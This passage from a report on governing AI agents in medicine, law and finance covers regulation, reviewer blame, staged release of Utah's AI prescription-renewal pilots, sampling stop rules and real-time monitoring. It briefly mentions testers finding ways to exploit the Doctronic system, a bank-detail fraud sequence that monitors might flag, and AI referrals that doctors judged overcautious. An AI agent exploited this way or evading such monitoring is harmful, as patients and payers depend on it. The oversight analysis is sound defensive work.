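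Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients, are regulated by FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires them to assign registered supervisors to their business and to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. In 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Investment advisers still owe their clients a duty of care when they use software. Under the Investment Advisers Act, a supervisor is not liable for another person's violation if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect it, and the supervisor carried out their part with no reason to think that others were ignoring theirs. This defence was written for supervising people, so it may not cover an agent's mistake, but it does base liability on what the supervisor could have done.

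American regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk called for "effective challenge" of banks' models by informed people, which depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence. A bank should apply this test to the people who approve its agent, even if its supervisor now uses different guidance. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's launch fails the test because they have an incentive to approve it.

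Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do, set checkpoints at which a person must approve significant or irreversible actions, and regularly check that this oversight still works. For a payments agent, an obvious checkpoint is before it changes a supplier's bank details. The framework doesn't set a tolerable error rate, and existing law still applies.

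The lending and advice rules would give little protection to the company whose agent pays suppliers. If the agent sends $10,000 to a fraudster, the company usually bears the loss unless it can recover the money or has insurance. The manager who released the payment is accountable to the employer, on terms set largely by the employment contract and the payment procedure.

### How the fields compare

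| Setting | Who reviews | What counts as review | Required accuracy | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems | Competent, trained people with authority | Being able to interpret, override and stop the system | "Appropriate"; the provider declares a figure | Provider for the design, deployer for oversight |
| EU decisions about individuals | A person with a real say | Deciding, not approving by routine | No figure | The organisation that controls the data |
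| US decision support in clinics | A health professional | Being able to check the basis independently | No figure | Doctor, clinic, sometimes the manufacturer |
| Denials of care in California | A licensed, competent professional | Considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's advice | No figure | Insurer |
| Court filings | Whoever signs | Checking each authority | No fabricated material | Signer, sometimes the firm |
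| US consumer lending | Nobody in particular | None required | No figure, but the reasons must be true | Lender |
| US broker-dealers | An assigned supervisor | Reasonably designed supervision | No figure | Firm and supervisor |

The rule for lawyers is the clearest because a false citation is easy to define and anyone with a legal database can find it. It doesn't work as well in medicine or finance, where most errors are wrong facts attributed to a real source. California's rule for insurers is a better model for a clinic because it specifies the records a reviewer must consider. A clinic could similarly require doctors to compare each proposed dose with the current prescription and the latest kidney result.

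The same agent can also be lawful in the United States but not in Europe. An American lender may refuse credit automatically if it gives proper reasons, while a European lender needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR and usually has to offer human intervention. A bank operating in both places would probably find it simplest to use the European process for everyone and also send refused American applicants a letter giving the reasons.

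### Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, because they absorb the blame for a system over which they had little control. A simple calculation supports the critics. A doctor who reviews 21,200 renewals a year from an agent with a 2% error rate, and catches 70% of its errors, will sign about 127 wrong renewals. The doctor didn't choose the agent, write its notes or set the caseload, and no group of reviewers in the trials described earlier caught as many as 70% of the errors.

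The criticism is weak for false citations, because a lawyer can look up every case in a brief, and looking up twenty cases is a small part of the work of preparing the brief. It is much stronger for omissions, which Williams argues no review of the output can reveal, even in principle. New York bar association ethics guidance questions whether "supervision-without-understanding" can work, but still tells lawyers to vet their tools for reliability and accuracy.

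An outdated dose falls between these cases. If the screen shows the current record beside the agent's proposal, a doctor who misses the difference has made an avoidable mistake. If it shows only "250 micrograms" and a genuine old letter, whoever designed the screen is mostly responsible for the mistake. A court applying an ordinary negligence standard may well agree and find the doctor not negligent. The patient then has to prove a case against the clinic or the software company, which is usually harder, and may receive no compensation.

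That possibility is the best reason for insisting on a named person. Software cannot lose a licence or pay damages. If no one has to answer for a decision, each organisation can say another is responsible, as SCHUFA did with the lenders. A person who must answer for a decision also has a reason to refuse to sign, and the authority to uphold that refusal if the employer takes the rules seriously. It is less certain that the threat of blame makes people check better. False citations still reach the courts after three years of sanctions, but AI use has grown over that time, so it is impossible to tell whether lawyers have become more careful.

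But one person can answer for the system while another reviews its outputs. The AI Act will make deployers responsible for their reviewers' training, authority and support, and the English court expects a firm's leaders to answer for its precautions. A clinic can divide responsibility this way now. Its medical director could sign for the threshold, the test results and the minute allowed per renewal, while the doctor signs only for comparing the proposed dose with the two records on the screen. A doctor who finds a minute too short should be able to stop the queue and give the reason in writing. The arrangement wouldn't bind a court, but if a patient were harmed, it would be evidence of who could have prevented the harm.

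## Releasing in stages and watching for errors

Tests on past cases can't fully show how an agent will behave at work, so an organisation should hand over decisions to it in stages and be ready to take them back.

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence needed to advance | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running silently | Staff, who don't see the agent's output | Error rate within the threshold on enough live cases | A serious error that nobody can explain |
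| Drafting | A person, who checks every output | The agent's error rate before correction is within the threshold, and reviewers catch planted errors | Too many errors before correction |
| Acting alone on a narrow class of cases | The agent, while a person checks a sample | Enough checked cases to confirm the threshold again | One grave error, or more sampled errors than the stop rule allows |
| Widening | The agent, with one new class added at a time | The same evidence for each new class | The same events, for that class or for all classes that share the cause |

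During silent running, the agent receives the same renewal requests as the doctors and writes its proposals to a log they can't see. A second doctor, who doesn't know which decision came from the agent, settles the disagreements and rechecks a random sample of the agreements. With 10,000 heart-drug renewals a year, the clinic would collect the 3,000 cases it needs in about four months. Nobody acts on the agent's output, so its errors harm no one. However, the clinic doesn't learn how carefully its doctors will check that output.

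An organisation that looks only at final decisions during the drafting stage can underestimate how often the agent is wrong. If the agent makes errors in 2% of renewals and doctors catch 95% of them, only 0.1% of final decisions are wrong, so the agent seems to meet the clinic's limit. When the doctors stop reviewing, the error rate for patients rises to 2%.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic's programme in Utah is a staged release. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, covers renewals of about 190 medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear, but not digoxin. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives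 them, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic guards against outdated information by checking the patient's photograph of a pill bottle or label against Surescripts, a prescription network. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Monthly random sampling follows, with extra audits after incidents (TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*).

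These samples are too small to verify strict thresholds. Legion's AI could pass with four disagreements in 250 and nine in 1,000, where the 95% upper bounds on its disagreement rate are 3.6% and 1.6%. Even perfect agreement on all 1,250 would only lower the upper bound to 0.24%, more than twice the clinic's limit for heart drugs.

Doctronic's 250 patients also average little more than one per medicine. Fortune (2026) reported a stricter rule of 250 renewals for each category of medication. If the categories are the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors would review 2,250 renewals before they were issued. An organisation writing its own scheme should state whether it counts patients, renewals or renewals of each drug.

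The results from the first five months, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports them, were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests the AI recommended renewing | 72% |
| Recommended renewals that the first doctor approved | 91% |
| Recommended renewals that the first or second doctor approved | 97% |
| Requests the AI passed to a doctor | 28% |
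| Passed requests where the doctor agreed with that choice | 69% |

In the other 9% of recommended renewals, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor looked only at renewals the first had not approved, so nobody checked the first doctor's approvals for mistakes. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the information its AI had gathered, so they could easily miss facts it had failed to collect. Utah has since started an independent review.

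Doctronic's AI would have failed Legion's 98% test. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, so a doctor might fail the test too. A better test would have other doctors settle the disagreements and count only those where the agent was wrong.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. They warned that patients who keep refilling drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They kept the power to change or cancel the pilot. Their reason justified not suspending the first phase, but it hardly applies to the third, when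 most renewals will have no such review.

Utah has moved slowly so far, which is reassuring. After about three months, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Officials later removed one drug from the list. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months into the programme, doctors were still approving every renewal.

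In October 2026 the state also extended its programme to other kinds of decision, adding three pilots that cover first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually run without human review. Nolla Health's acne pilot has three stages of physician review (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The acne pilot needs its own evidence, because a first prescription requires a diagnosis and a renewal usually doesn't. Doctronic supported its renewal pilot with evidence from a different kind of decision. The company cited 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of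 the time.

The same stages can apply to legal and financial work, though neither the Doctronic nor the Legion scheme covers it. The company's payments agent needs about 330 error-free payments to usual accounts to meet its 0.9% threshold. It could collect these while running silently, collect another 330 while drafting, and then pay invoices under $1,000 on its own before moving up to the $15,000 limit. The law firm can't collect 30,000 past deadlines, so its agent should stay permanently at the drafting stage for deadlines.

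### What a sample can detect

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 0.1%, and a reviewer checks a random 5%. The agent makes an average of one error a day, and the reviewer, who checks 50 decisions a day, sees one about every 20 days. The other 19 errors in that time go unseen. If the reviewer recognises only 46% of the errors they see, as the very experienced radiologists did, they find one only about every 43 days.

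A stop rule has to work with these small numbers. An organisation might stop the agent if the reviewer finds three errors in any 20 working days (1,000 checks). An agent at the 0.1% threshold has about an 8% chance of triggering the rule in a 20-day period. If its error rate rises to 0.5%, the chance is 88%. Even at that rate, a reviewer who misses nothing needs 12 working days on average to find three errors, and by then the agent has made 60 errors in total. An error that could kill someone should stop the agent the first time it occurs.

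Checking a fixed percentage of decisions also gives small organisations very little evidence. At 1,000 decisions a day, a 5% sample produces 3,000 checks in 60 working days. If the clinic let its agent decide all 10,000 yearly heart-drug renewals on its own, a 5% sample would take six years to produce 3,000 checks. The clinic should first decide how many checks it needs and by when, then calculate the percentage.

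The organisation can find more errors with the same number of checks by choosing more carefully which decisions to check. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily decisions are serious or unusual, such as renewals after a hospital stay, and account for half of the errors.

| | Grave or unusual | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 100 | 900 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 0.056% |
| Random sample: checks a day | 5 | 45 |
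| Random sample: one error found every | 40 days | 40 days |
| Weighted sample: checks a day | 40 | 10 |
| Weighted sample: one error found every | 5 days | 180 days |

The reviewer still checks 50 decisions a day but finds an error about every five days instead of every 20, and nearly all of those errors are in the cases where they do most harm. But the reviewer learns little about ordinary cases. The reviewer checks only one in 90 of these, so to estimate the overall error rate, the organisation has to count each error found among them as 90 errors, and each error among the grave cases as 2.5. It should still keep some random checks, because it may be wrong about which cases are risky.

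If a doctor checks a prescription renewal after the patient has taken the tablets, the check mainly helps later patients. For drugs where an error is hard to undo, the software can hold the sampled renewals until a doctor has checked them.

### What changes after release

An agent's memory fills up after release, and its reviewers may pay less attention as months pass without an error. The cases it handles change too. A clinic that takes over a nursing home's patients will have many more people with failing kidneys. When a court shortens a filing period, every deadline a law firm's agent calculated under the old rule may become wrong on the same day.

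Vendors also change their products. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may significantly alter an AI tool after a health system adopts it, with less scrutiny than the tool received at the start. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals, since doctors considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Those referrals amount to about 9% of all requests. If Doctronic did this, the system would start approving cases that it previously passed to doctors, and the earlier approval results wouldn't cover them. Utah's officials say they are in no hurry for Doctronic to make this change.

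In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals need to change how they look for such problems. Older medical software, such as a program that predicts sepsis, was trained for one task on one group of patients, so its accuracy reliably declined as patients changed. A general language model was never trained for a particular hospital's patients, so hospitals can't assume that it will decline in the same way. It may behave differently after a change in its instructions, its inputs or the medical knowledge it needs. Hospitals therefore have good reason to retest after such changes as well as on fixed dates.

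They propose capability-based monitoring, in which a hospital groups tasks that rely on the same ability of the same model, such as summarising or retrieving documents, and monitors them together rather than separately. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, visit notes and discharge instructions. Staff report a few missing facts in each type of summary, too few to stand out. Only by combining the reports does the hospital find that the model drops facts when its input exceeds a certain length. One fix then corrects the problem in all three.

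Pooling reports across tasks helps distinguish a real rise in errors from chance. Suppose the clinic's agent writes renewals, referral letters and reminders from one memory store, and staff normally report two missing facts a month for each task. One month they report four for each. Chance alone would produce four or more reports for a single task about one month in seven, but 12 or more across all three only about one month in 50.

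Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen the outputs cheaply and often, with people reviewing those it flags. People should also sample the outputs it passes, as in testing before release. The proposal is a framework without test results and doesn't yet specify how often to check or how many errors should raise an alarm. Kellogg and colleagues also accept that the riskiest uses, including treatment recommendations that no person reviews, still need their own monitoring. The clinic's agent falls into this group once it acts alone, so pooling should supplement rather than replace its sampled review.

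They also recommend that staff regularly practice working without AI so they can take over when a model has to go offline. Staff also need enough time to do this. If the clinic's agent has been deciding 28,800 renewals a year on its own and then stops, doctors have to find nearly six extra hours a day. A clinic that can't spare those hours will be tempted to ignore its own stop rule.

### Stopping a bad action before it happens

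Sampling finds most errors late or never, so software also has to check every action. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a paper from the non-profit Partnership on AI with academic and company co-authors, calls for automated systems that watch an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and halt it or call a person. The need for this monitoring depends on the stakes, whether the organisation can reverse the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Persistent memory and a free choice of tools both increase the need. By all these measures, the company's payments agent has a high need for monitoring.

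Partnership on AI recommends controls before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. For the payments agent, the fixed rules on changed bank details and daily totals apply before a payment, and software could look for suspicious sequences of steps. Reading an e-mail, changing a supplier's bank details and paying the new account may each look normal, but together they fit a common fraud.

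Monitoring can cost as much as running the agent, and a poorly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people who receive its alerts. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of errors but also flags 2% of correct decisions. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and one is wrong, the monitor raises about 22 false alarms for every real one, and staff would soon start dismissing its alerts. Fixed checks against the current record should produce far fewer false alarms and can also catch outdated information. A monitor that detects only unusual behaviour would probably miss an old digoxin dose, because the agent is behaving as it always does.

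### Correcting a false memory

Suppose a faulty update restores old doses in 300 patients' notes, and the clinic discovers this 30 days later. If each patient renews about every 90 days, the agent has used about 100 of the wrong doses. The clinic should immediately block the 300 notes, stop the agent from renewing those patients' prescriptions, and save a copy of the memory store for the investigation.

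The clinic then has to trace the decisions the notes affected. This is quick if the log records which version of which notes the agent read for each decision. Doctronic's agreement requires a log of every decision point. Without a log, the clinic might have to recheck all of the roughly 2,400 renewals the agent decided alone that month. The clinic also has to look for copies of the error. If the agent put a wrong dose in a referral letter, or wrote a new note that the dose "has been stable since 2024", correcting the original note won't correct the copy.

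Doctors should first contact the roughly 100 patients who had renewals, starting with those on the most dangerous drugs, and tell the pharmacies at the same time. The other 200 need a corrected note before their next renewal. A law firm would have to tell the client, and possibly the court if it had already filed something that relied on the error. The company should call the bank first, because the chance of recovering a payment falls quickly. Kellogg and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance who will find the cause of a fault and who needs to hear about it.

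Restoring the whole memory store from the last backup before the fault would create new stale memories. If 500 of the clinic's heart-drug patients have a dose change each year, the backup would lack about 42 correct changes from March. The clinic should either use the current prescription records to correct the 300 notes, or load the backup and process March's letters again with repaired software. It should keep the wrong notes, marked as wrong, because they explain the decisions the agent based on them.

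Before the agent acts alone again, the developers should add the case to its tests and check every other task that uses the store for the same fault. The agent then returns to the drafting stage, because the repair has changed the system that passed the earlier tests.
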